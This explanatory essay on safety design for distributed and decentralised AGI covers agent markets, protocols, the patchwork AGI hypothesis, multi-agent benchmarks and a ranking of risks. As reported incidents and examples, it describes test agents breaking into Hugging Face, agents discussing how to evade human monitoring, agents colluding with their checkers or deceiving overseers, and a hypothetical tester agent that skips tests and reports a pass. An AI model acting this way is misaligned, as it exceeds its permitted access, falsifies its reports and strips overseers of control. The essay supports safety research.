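# Safety by Design for Distributed and Decentralised AGI

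## What distributed and decentralised AI systems are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that could perform any task people routinely perform. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that most work on making AGI safe assumes a single system from a single developer, who can test it before release and add safeguards. But general intelligence might come from many AI agents working together, or from a model that no single body trains or runs. An agent is an AI model with tools and a control program that lets it pursue a task over many steps. For example, it may search the web, write a program, run it and correct the errors. A distributed AGI would cover the full range of human cognitive tasks through many cooperating parts, none of which could do so alone. Nobody has built one, but companies already run agents in large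 groups, and agents with different owners have begun to deal with each other, so someone has to decide now who may join such a system, what its members may do and who can halt them.

An AI system can be spread over many machines, controlled by many parties, or made up of many agents with different goals. Each property can occur without the others, but people often confuse them by using "distributed" and "decentralised" as synonyms. A commercial chatbot runs on thousands of processors, but one company controls it and one model produces the answers. Two agents negotiating a price for rival firms have opposed goals even if both run on the same laptop. When volunteers train a model together on their own computers, the machines have many owners, but the result is a single model. A system is distributed if many parts share its work, and decentralised if many parties control it and none of them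 can direct or stop the whole. The difference matters for safety because rules only protect people if someone can enforce them.

### Four arrangements

In a single-operator swarm, one organisation runs many agents at once. OpenAI was running one in July 2026, when agents it was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers keep AI models and datasets. The agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents in its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI ran every agent and had the authority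 to stop any of them, which in principle makes this arrangement at least as easy to control as any other, but it detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

An operated agent market is a platform on which agents of different owners trade services under one operator's rules. Google Cloud's AI Agent Marketplace, which opened in 2025, is an early and partial example. Outside companies offer their agents there and Google decides which ones to list, but the customers are businesses, not other agents. On Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents interact a lot but hardly trade. The philosopher John Gray reports in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* (2026) that it quickly drew over a million members, some of which discussed how to evade human monitoring, though he adds that some people suspect human interference.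 If an operator cannot tell its agents from people, it can still expel members but has little idea who they are.

Anyone can join a permissionless network without approval, and no operator can shut it down. SingularityNET, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel helped found in 2017, is close to permissionless. It keeps its list of AI services on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, and anyone can add a service. A website that displays the list can leave a service out, but the entry stays on the ledger, and a buyer who knows about it can still reach the seller.

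Decentralised training differs from the other three because participants contribute computing power to one model. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect organised such a run for INTELLECT-1, a language model with ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Independent contributors supplied machines from three continents and could join or leave during training. Prime Intellect still coordinated the run, so the training was less decentralised than its name suggests. The company's control over the model ended when it released INTELLECT-1 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run or alter them.

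| Arrangement | Who admits a participant | Who can limit it | Who can stop the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-operator swarm | The organisation that runs the agents | The same organisation | The same organisation, if it notices in time |
| Operated agent market | The operator | The operator; each owner, for its own agents | The operator can close the platform, though the agents may go on running elsewhere |
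| Permissionless network | Nobody: whoever follows the protocol is in | Other participants, by refusing to deal | Nobody; each owner can stop only its own agents |
| Decentralised training | The organiser, or a joining rule that the organiser wrote | The organiser, by rejecting a contributor's results | The organiser during the run; nobody once the weights are public |

Courts and hosting companies can act from outside in all four cases, but in a permissionless network they have to find the owners one at a time.

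### How agents find and hire one another

Agents from different makers can cooperate only if they share a format for requests and replies. Two open standards now provide most of that format. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI systems to data and tools. A program that offers a tool, such as a database search, sends the agent a list of available operations, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The agent picks an operation, sends the inputs and gets back the result. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, connects agents to other agents. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a short file that lists its skills, its network address and how to log in. A client reads the card at a known address or in a registry of agents, then sends a task. The agent that receives the task reports on progress, asks for more information if necessary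 and returns the finished work.

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the division of labour with four agents producing a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits up the job and sends Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses trends in those figures against the market background. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. Agent A would use the A2A protocol to pass work to the other three, and Agent B would reach its search engine through MCP.

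The example assumes that none of the four could write the report unaided. This is slightly dated, since a capable agent in 2026 with a search tool, a document reader and a code interpreter could do the whole job. But the example does show how a group can gain an ability that its members lack, provided each can discover what the others offer. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that the spread of communication standards may drive general capability as much as improvements in the agents themselves do. They also warn that the network stays sparse if connecting an agent takes a lot of effort, but if standards make it nearly effortless, the agent economy could grow complex faster than anyone builds protections for it.

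Neither protocol establishes which agents can be trusted. A card contains its publisher's own claims, and an agent that advertises excellent code may write bad code. In an operated market, the operator can check these claims before listing an agent. A network without an operator needs another way even to find candidates, and *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. The paper contrasts the problem with file sharing, where a user requests a known file by its identifier and the network only has to find who has it. A request to analyse a dataset, write a report and draw the figures has no such identifier. In the proposed design, the agent compresses the request into a short, fixed-size digest and broadcasts it. Other agents read the digest, judge whether the job suits them and ask to connect. Before work starts, the parties verify identities,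 check reputations and agree on payment, responsibilities and procedure. Zhang and colleagues support parts of the design with simulations and a prototype for checking identities, but they have not deployed the full system, so it is unknown how it would work among many self-interested strangers.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Researchers were dividing problems among cooperating programs long before language models. Distributed artificial intelligence became a field in the mid-1970s and drew on sociology and economics, while the rest of AI drew on psychology. One branch, distributed problem solving, dealt with programs that share a goal, and its main difficulty was how to divide a task and combine the results. The other branch, multi-agent systems, studied how to coordinate programs whose goals may differ. In the 1980s, work on market-based computing added prices as a way to allocate machines'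 time.

In 2019 Gabriel Axel Montes and Ben Goertzel made a political case for decentralising AI. They argued that a few large companies dominated AI development, and that an open market of AI services on a blockchain would spread the benefits and control more widely. Goertzel had a stake in that conclusion through his involvement in SingularityNET. Tomašev and colleagues cite the two as forerunners, along with Eric Drexler's 2019 model of AI as a collection of services. But they are concerned with a different danger, that a network might become generally intelligent without anybody having planned it.

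The patchwork AGI hypothesis, which Tomašev and colleagues published in December 2025 and have since revised, holds that general capability may first appear "through coordination in groups of sub-AGI individual agents with complementary skills and affordances". Affordances are what an agent can do given its tools and access. Each agent falls short of general intelligence, but the group reaches it by sending each task to the member that does it best, or by breaking up tasks that no member can do alone. Tomašev and colleagues call this scenario highly plausible and ask researchers to prepare for it, but they don't claim that a single general model is impossible or even less likely.

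Tomašev and colleagues describe several ways a patchwork AGI could arise. Skills might accumulate slowly across the network, or the introduction of a much better orchestrator might bring the change about suddenly. There may be no orchestrator if agents can find one another and buy the skills they lack. A collective that sets its own objectives and hires humans only for narrow or physical jobs would still count as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense. They worry less about developers who assemble a modular AGI on purpose, since those developers could add safeguards as they go.

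Part of their case is that today's models are uneven, solving some hard problems but failing at easy ones, and cannot work on a task for long. They cite a time horizon below three hours for most models on software tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. This evidence is dated, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as of May 2026, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. As single models improve, there is less need for a patchwork of models, although long coding tasks are only one part of general intelligence. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, also expect that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents", but Google DeepMind's own institute published their essay, so it is weak independent confirmation.

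How would anyone know that a patchwork AGI had emerged? A single model can sit a standard set of tests, but a network may have no clear moment of arrival. The criterion that Tomašev and colleagues propose is that a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to meet a threshold for general intelligence. They suggest watching three things:

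- the hardest tasks that the most capable coalitions of agents can complete;
- the rate at which new collaborations between agents produce new kinds of ability;
- the pattern of contacts, in case a stable and heavily connected group forms that acts as a lasting "intelligence core".

If the change is gradual, they would track trends as well as thresholds. They give no number for any threshold. The main criterion is hard to apply because an observer would need to know what every member can do by itself. A tight cluster of agents may also be just a few firms that trade with each other every day.

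### The four-layer framework

Against this possibility Tomašev and colleagues propose a market for agents with protections in four layers:

1. Market design sets the rules of the trading environment. The measures include sandboxes (environments whose connections to the outside are blocked or checked), fees for harmful side effects, tamper-proof logs, automatic halts, identities that lead back to a legal owner, reputation scores, forfeitable deposits and limits on sudden growth in capability.
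2. Baseline agent safety covers what each agent must satisfy to enter and to stay: resistance to attack, reliable shutdown, a sandbox of its own, alignment, decisions that an auditor can trace, and defences against malicious prompts from other agents.
3. Monitoring and oversight means tracking risk indicators in real time, looking for intelligence cores, attacking the market on purpose to find its weaknesses, and giving trained human overseers the authority to intervene.
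4. Regulation supplies legal liability, standards, insurance, measures against agent monopolies and international coordination.

The reasoning is defence in depth. No single measure is likely to suffice, but several together may if they fail for largely unrelated reasons. That condition is hard to meet here because the defences include AI judges, prompt filters and automated overseers. If developers build these on the same underlying model, one trick may get past them all.

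The framework also depends heavily on an operator to keep the central directory of identities, collect the fees and order a halt. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their scheme needs some central enforcement, and that whoever captures it, whether a powerful human group or the patchwork AGI itself, could disable the protections or use them as weapons. A market with an operator could adopt most of the first layer now, at least as policy. A permissionless network has no operator to do this, so the measures would have to be built into the shared software or the terms on which participants agree to deal.

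All of this is a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments. They write that many of the measures "are yet to be fully developed in practice" and call them an open research challenge.

A Russian-language news report of 1 December 2026, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* ("Google DeepMind scientists propose preparing a defence against collective superintelligence"), seems to describe the same work. It mentions five DeepMind scientists, including Tomašev, and uses the name patchwork AGI, but it sorts the protections into detection, containment and accountability. Because it gives neither a title nor a date for the DeepMind text, the article could be a late account of the existing paper or news of a further one. The measures are familiar, but the article adds that the scientists concede that agents' identifiers can be copied and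 forged, that watching every interaction may be too expensive, and that there is no convincing sign yet of a collective with the breadth of general intelligence.

### An open market for research and coding

Suppose that agents can hire one another for research and programming in a market open to any owner. A drug company's agent is checking whether a published result about a protein holds up. It hires one agent to collect the relevant papers and another to repeat the statistical analysis. The second agent writes its own code but pays a third to test it. Four owners now contribute to the answer, and the drug company chose only two of the three agents it depends on. If the tester skips the tests and reports that everything passed, the tester and the analyst are both still paid, and the company's agent receives a confident report based on untested code.

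The company's options depend on whether the market has an operator. If it does, the company can complain, and the operator can inspect the logs, withhold the tester's fee and remove the tester from the directory. On a permissionless network, the company can refuse to hire that tester again and warn others, but the tester's owner can come back the same afternoon under another name.

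## Whether centralised designs will dominate

The drug company's remedy against a dishonest tester depended on whether the market had an operator, so a designer needs some idea of whether one will exist. Work, ownership and control can be distributed independently, so each needs its own forecast. A designer has to consider whether hard tasks will go to groups of agents or to a single agent, whether the agents in a group will belong to different owners, and whether anyone will be able to close the network on which they meet.

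### The economic case for many agents

Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most capable models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses often buy a cheaper one that is good enough. Someone who wants to sort invoices gains nothing from a model that can also prove theorems. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a model tuned for invoices might still cost slightly less, and there would still be demand for many specialised models. Progress would then depend heavily on routers, programs that choose which model should handle each request.

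A router that chooses a model only once, from the opening request, has little information to base that choice on when the task takes a hundred steps. *AgentBaton* (2026) tests handing the task from one model to another partway through. A capable model can draft the plan or produce the difficult intermediate results before a cheaper model continues from the same files. Alternatively, the cheaper model can gather information first and then hand the hard part to the capable one. On two benchmarks, handovers achieved combinations of accuracy and cost that no single model in the comparison offered. But a company that sells both an expensive and a cheap model can make this saving without involving any other company.

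Dispersed knowledge is a better reason to expect several owners. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons not to hand over their records, so an outside agent cannot learn from them, however capable it is. A hospital's own agent can use the records to answer a question without moving them out of the hospital. Tomašev and colleagues add that the control program around a model tends to specialise it, because engineers build in knowledge of one field at the expense of others.

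Tomašev and colleagues also expect groups of agents to avoid some problems of human organisations. Agents exchange information quickly and may be copies of one model, and a coordinator can deal with each one directly, without layers of managers. On this view, collective intelligence may grow with the number of agents and how densely they are connected, given enough computing power. The same advantages would help a company that directs all its agents centrally, as Tomašev and colleagues partly concede.

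### The case for one general model

General models keep taking over work that used to need specialists, including the four-agent financial report. Routines that engineers write into control programs to make up for a model's weakness also become unnecessary when the next model doesn't have that weakness. Noam Brown, who researches multi-agent systems at OpenAI, argued against relying too much on such scaffolds and on routers on the podcast Latent Space in June 2025.

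Hiring a specialist also has costs. Suppose a general model does a job for a dollar and a specialist does it for sixty cents. If finding the specialist, checking its work and arranging payment costs another fifty cents, the buyer should use the general model. The economist Ronald Coase explained why firms exist in much the same way in 1937, arguing that they do for themselves what would cost more to buy on a market. Shared protocols reduce the cost of finding an agent but do little to reduce the cost of checking its work. And if the general model's price falls to ten cents, a specialist can save the buyer at most ten cents.

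Dividing a task among several agents loses information, even when one owner runs the whole group. A single agent keeps the history of its work in one memory, whereas the members of a group have to compress what they know into messages and use computing power to write and read them. Whether the benefits of dividing the task outweigh these drawbacks is an empirical question.

### Controlled comparisons

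Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups in 260 configurations. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, and gave single agents and groups the same tools, prompts and total budget of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The groups had four structures:

- In an independent group, agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
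- In an orchestrated group, one agent divides the task, checks the results and combines them.
- In a peer-to-peer group, agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator but also lets members write to each other.

Kim and colleagues call the peer-to-peer structure "decentralised", but only the messaging is decentralised, because the same experimenters controlled every agent. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate under three of the structures.

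| Task | Single agent | Independent | Orchestrated | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Financial analysis divides well because one agent can study company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. The planning task is to build an object from materials in the game. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and builds the object in three turns. The orchestrated group assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. Even hybrid groups, which lost the least on this task, did 39% worse than a single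 agent. On a sixth benchmark, which tests command-line work, independent groups gained 1.7% and orchestrated groups lost 19.2%. Across all benchmarks and structures, the average effect of using a group was −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues also estimated from transcripts how far errors multiplied. With a single agent set at 1, the factor was 4.4 for orchestrated groups, 5.1 for hybrids, 7.8 for peer-to-peer groups and 17.2 for independent ones. The factor measures the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Independent groups failed 63% of tasks on average, against 53% for single agents, while orchestrated and peer-to-peer groups failed about as often as single agents. The order of the factors is plausible, since an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer and an independent group has nobody to do so. But the factor had no significant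 effect on performance once the analysis allowed for other kinds of coordination overhead.

A single agent took 7 turns on average and an orchestrated group took 28. Doubling the size of a group roughly tripled the number of turns. Kim and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once the group grows beyond three or four agents.

They propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops being worthwhile once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. It held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. However, the peer-to-peer groups' gain on office tasks contradicts it, and the statistical term behind it was no longer significant when the analysis allowed for similarities between runs on the same benchmark. If the rule holds, there will be less reason to use a group on today's tasks as models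 improve, though people will then attempt harder ones.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. Each had the same number of model calls during a search for better prompts. On 134 household tasks in a text game, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference well within chance, and the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty. All the roles used the same small, seven-billion-parameter model, so they had little scope to specialise, and a larger model might behave differently.

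Larger groups also have problems. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent in web development was lowest at about eight agents and rose after that. In *AgentWorld* (2026), which tests groups in a simulated world, the four main models succeeded on 50% to 100% of survival tasks but only 8% to 46% of trading tasks, a bad sign for agent markets. *AgentWorld* also reports that less than a third of actions contributed to success even for the best model, Gemini, but that average counts every failed task as zero. In the tasks that Gemini's agents completed, the share works out at about 60%.

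### Agents trained to work together

None of these comparisons tested large groups of models that had learned to cooperate. Developers usually improve agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and a reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. When a group is rewarded, it is hard to tell which agents contributed to the success. Kimi K2.5's developers avoided this problem by training only the orchestrator. *Avalon-M1* (2026) instead describes training the model in every role at once on a collective reward. Hierarchies and divisions of labour emerged, and agents offered each other more help as training went on.

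OpenAI has disclosed less about its method. Brown said in interviews in autumn 2026, summarised by the newsletter Understanding AI, that OpenAI sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone, and incoming messages disrupted them. Brown called the training very difficult but did not explain how OpenAI overcame the difficulty.

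The most striking result of this work concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says staff set groups of agents to work on this and other famous problems on 1 September. They asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to disprove it. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the result. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents produced a disproof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then translated the disproof into Lean, a language in which a computer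 can check each step. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported soon afterwards that nobody had independently verified the disproof.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under OpenAI's mathematicians, who chose the problems and decided where to add more agents. OpenAI also owned the model and could have stopped the run at any time. If the proof stands, it shows that a very large group of agents can do first-rate work, but it is not evidence of decentralised control.

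The agents seem to have worked mostly alone. On Navier–Stokes they sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens, or around three messages per agent per hour and 48,000 tokens of other work per message. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, an entire group had about 4,800 tokens per task. A group with a much larger token budget can coordinate and still have enough left for the work itself, so the limit of three or four agents that Kim and colleagues found probably doesn't apply here.

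Few others could repeat the exercise, because OpenAI had not released the model it used. Many organisations could find the money. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, though the internal model's real cost is unknown.

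The model may also have mattered more than the number of agents. Understanding AI reports that Brown said he would not attribute even 10% of the credit to the multi-agent approach. A thousand agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not run that experiment because of the expense. Similarly, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. Although 100 agents were far ahead after two hours, groups of 10 or 30 caught up when they had longer.

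Economists describe such diminishing returns with an exponent λ, where N workers finish a task as fast as N<sup>λ</sup> workers would if they never hindered each other. Toby Ord of Oxford University puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At those values, 100 agents would finish 10 to 25 times sooner than one agent but do 4 to 10 times as much work in total. The futurist Ramez Naam concludes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents increases speed much more than the ability to solve harder problems. A September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, is evidence against his conclusion. Understanding AI reports that the paper's teams of agents beat single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and that only a team finished one of the tasks.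 Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress, but there are few examples.

### Work, ownership and control

Work will almost certainly be distributed among agents, because companies already do this and will pay for speed. Most groups will probably have tens of agents, since most of the measured benefit lies at that scale. It is less clear that groups can do things a single agent never could. Comparing single agents with trained groups, using current models, equal tokens and no deadline, would help settle this. If single agents matched the groups on long tasks, the case for a distributed AGI would rest on speed and cost alone.

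In ordinary commerce, agents are likely to belong to different owners, because the firms that hold the data will want their own agents. Mixed ownership is less likely inside the most capable systems. When Kim and colleagues mixed models of different strengths and makers in web research, orchestrated groups scored 12.6 percentage points below groups made up only of the strong model. Peer-to-peer groups gained 2 points, largely because of their stronger member. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* classes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a swarm from a single provider and predicts swarms from several providers in the near future. Growing volumes of paid work between different owners' agents would support this prediction, as would a mixed group that beat the best swarm one company could deploy.

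A network with no operator looks unlikely to produce the first AGI. The strongest models run on their owners' machines, and the owners can cut off access. Buyers also want someone to complain to when a job goes wrong. This judgement should change if models with open weights catch up with the best closed ones, if decentralised training reaches a comparable scale, or if a permissionless network starts to win demanding work from markets that have operators. But a system can also end up without an operator unintentionally. Two companies' agents can find each other through A2A and trade without a platform. Each company can stop its own agent, but nobody can stop both. Designers therefore can't rely on an operator to oversee interactions between two such systems, even when each company or marketplace has its own.

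## Which risks to guard against first

Designers usually rank risks by multiplying a harm's likelihood by its severity. Where agents trade without a shared operator, designers also need to consider whether anyone could still intervene for the ranking to be useful.

### How to rank the risks

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, separate a failure mode, which is the mechanism by which a system fails, from a risk, which also includes how probable the failure is and how severe its consequences would be. They take three stages from ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management: identify what could happen, analyse how likely and damaging it is, and decide whether to accept it. They stop before the decision, which depends on the deployment, and they cover only systems that one organisation controls. A designer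 can complete the process for any arrangement in five steps:

1. Describe each failure as a sequence of events in this particular system. "The agents might collude" is too vague to rank, but "two suppliers' pricing agents might learn to keep prices high" is specific enough.
2. Estimate how likely it is within a fixed period, such as a year, and note whether the estimate rests on real incidents, experiments or argument alone.
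3. Estimate the loss if nobody intervenes, and mark any harm that nobody could undo.
4. Estimate the chance that somebody stops it in time. That person has to notice the problem, have the authority to act and have a switch that works, all before the harm is complete.
5. Multiply the likelihood, the loss and the chance that nobody stops it. Consider irreversible catastrophes separately, because any estimate of their likelihood will be rough and there is no second attempt.

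Suppose a billing error has a 20% chance of happening in a year and would cost $1 million, while a leak of customer records has a 2% chance and would cost $10 million. Both have an expected cost of $200,000. But if staff would catch the billing error before it did any damage nine times out of ten, and the leak only one time in ten, the expected cost falls to $20,000 for the billing error and $180,000 for the leak.

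Designers can easily overestimate the chance of intervention. OpenAI could have stopped any of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it noticed too late. A designer should therefore estimate how long overseers need to notice a problem and halt it, and compare that with how long the agents need to do the damage.

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel adds three more conditions: how widely a harm spreads, whether anyone can trace who caused it, and whether a remedy exists. For example, a company can repair a hacked computer, but nobody can recall a virus once it is out.

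Some failures on the list may occur even with a single agent. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) review 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and warn that it is easy to mistake a failure in a group for one caused by the group. If a single agent would make the same mistake, the fix is probably to improve that agent.

### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, and each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. If one failure ruins the job, the job's chance of success is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. For 99% of jobs to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.99% of the time. A checker that corrects nine errors out of ten would raise each step's reliability from 99% to 99.9%, and the job would then succeed about 90% of the time.

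However, Reid and colleagues say that an agent typically accepts a flawed input from another agent where a human colleague might question it. In their hypothetical example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. These three agents do what their designers intended, so testing each one separately would find nothing wrong.

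The usual remedy for unreliable parts is to have several do the same work, which helps only if they fail on different occasions. If 100 reviewers each miss 1% of fraudulent payments independently, there is practically no chance that they all miss the same one. If the reviewers are copies of one model, all 100 may miss the same 1%, so together they catch no more fraud than one would. Their agreement also looks like strong evidence that the payment is legitimate. Buying models from several companies helps less than one might expect because, as Reid and colleagues point out, different models often share training data and methods.

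The same similarity can help agents that work in sequence. If all 100 steps in the earlier example failed on the same 1% of jobs, the other 99% would succeed. Before deciding how much to worry about using copies, a designer therefore has to know whether the agents build on each other's work or check it.

Agents can also fail to coordinate when each correctly follows a different convention. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The models are old and the test was small, but better reasoning alone wouldn't let a driver predict which side a stranger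 will choose.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide failures according to what the agents want and what people want from them. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to achieve it together. They are in conflict when they have different goals and reach an outcome that some of them could improve without making anyone else worse off. Conflict in this sense includes overfishing as well as wars and lawsuits. Agents collude when they cooperate even though people wanted them to compete.

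Miscoordination is common but usually the least serious of these risks. Reid and colleagues imagine a retailer whose forecasting agent predicts a surge in demand for old games consoles. One agent orders a huge stock while another raises the price by 250%, and the consoles don't sell. The retailer loses money, but it can correct both agents the same day. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and predicting each other, except where there is no time to communicate, such as when driving.

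Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents improve, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing its own side's interests. In one benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe, agents share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the most advanced of 15 language models, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. In another experiment, agents ran eight simulated countries, and all five models tested showed some form of escalation even though they had peaceful options. Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may be more patient, but each agent will still have an incentive to take more than its share. Hammond and colleagues also note that AI could help settle disputes by searching for compromises and monitoring agreements.

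Having one owner reduces conflict between agents but doesn't eliminate it. A company's sales and finance agents may compete for the same budget, and Reid and colleagues consider this most likely when departments deploy their own agents. In a centralised system, the corresponding risk is domination, in which one party never has to compromise because nobody can resist it.

Collusion already has a precedent in much simpler software. Hammond and colleagues report that after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by 28% where two stations competed. A greater danger is that agents might collude with the agents meant to check them, since many proposals for controlling AI rely on one system to expose another's mistakes. A centralised system avoids collusion between owners, but it has equivalent risks, because a monopoly can set prices alone and a single model can deceive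 its overseers.

### Errors, incentives and responsibility

Cascading errors and shared flaws are likely wherever agents depend on each other. The corresponding risk in a centralised system is a single point of failure, a component whose breakdown stops everything. A network with decentralised ownership can have one too. If a thousand companies run their own agents on the same developer's model, a faulty update can disable all the agents at once.

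Competition can fill a market with unsafe agents even if no owner wants that. In the earlier example, the tester that skips its tests can work faster and charge less than an honest rival, and buyers who can't tell the difference will choose it. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same to happen with safety checks, which use computing power and slow an agent down. A company that owns all the agents can order them all to run the checks. But it still competes with other companies, so centralisation may only move the pressure to skip checks from agents to their developers.

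The risk of misuse depends on who can refuse a request. The operator of a central service can reject a customer and investigate a pattern of suspicious requests. If someone divides a harmful project among agents with different owners, each owner may see only a part that looks innocent. Goertzel points out that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Centralisation makes it easier to prevent misuse by customers, but harder to prevent misuse by the owner or by a thief who takes over the system.

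Untraceable responsibility does little harm by itself but makes the other risks worse. Tomašev and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands", in which a long chain of delegated decisions may leave no single agent fully responsible. If nobody can find the responsible owner, nobody can stop that owner's agent or make the owner pay for damage, and careless owners have less reason to become careful. With a central system, people at least know which company to sue, although that company may control the evidence.

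### Gradual loss of human influence

The slowest risk is that people gradually lose influence over their institutions, which could happen without any agent breaking a rule. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, those needs weaken. People may keep their right to vote, but governments would have less to lose by ignoring them. These changes could reinforce each other, since a company that no longer needs workers could use its profits to lobby against laws that protect them.

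Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) considered part of this problem in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies. They thought human skills might lose most of their economic value while returns on capital became extraordinary. They proposed giving everyone capital by gradually distributing tradable rights to unclaimed resources in space. But property rights are only valuable if courts and police enforce them, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that such institutions may stop depending on people.

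The likelihood is very uncertain because the argument rests on how institutions have behaved in the past, not on measurements of a society run by AI. People can intervene today, but this would become harder as they lost influence, and there may never be an obvious moment to raise the alarm. In the centralised version of this risk, a company or government that controls AGI takes power directly. People would know whom to oppose, but they might have much less time.

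The ratings below are judgements about an open market of present-day agents, except in the last row, which looks further ahead.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Who could still intervene | Centralised counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | High | Low to moderate | The owners, usually in time | A planning mistake |
| Conflict | Moderate | Moderate; extreme in military use | An authority over all parties | Domination by one party |
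| Collusion | Moderate | Moderate to high | Anyone able to detect it and act | A monopoly, or one deceptive model |
| Cascading errors | High | Moderate | Whoever can halt the agents quickly | A single point of failure |
| Shared flaws | High | Moderate to high | The model's developer and its users | The same flaw in one central model |
| Competition that rewards unsafe agents | High | Moderate, but it adds to other risks | An operator or regulator | A race between developers |
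| Misuse | High | Low to extreme | Each owner; nobody once weights are public | Misuse by the owner or a thief |
| Untraceable responsibility | High | Mostly indirect | Whoever recorded identities beforehand | A known company that hides evidence |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Very uncertain | Extreme | Governments and voters, while they still have influence | Concentration of power |

### Is decentralisation safer?

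Decentralisation reduces the risks in the right-hand column, often by increasing those in the left-hand column. Its advocates disagree about how to get the reduction without the increase.

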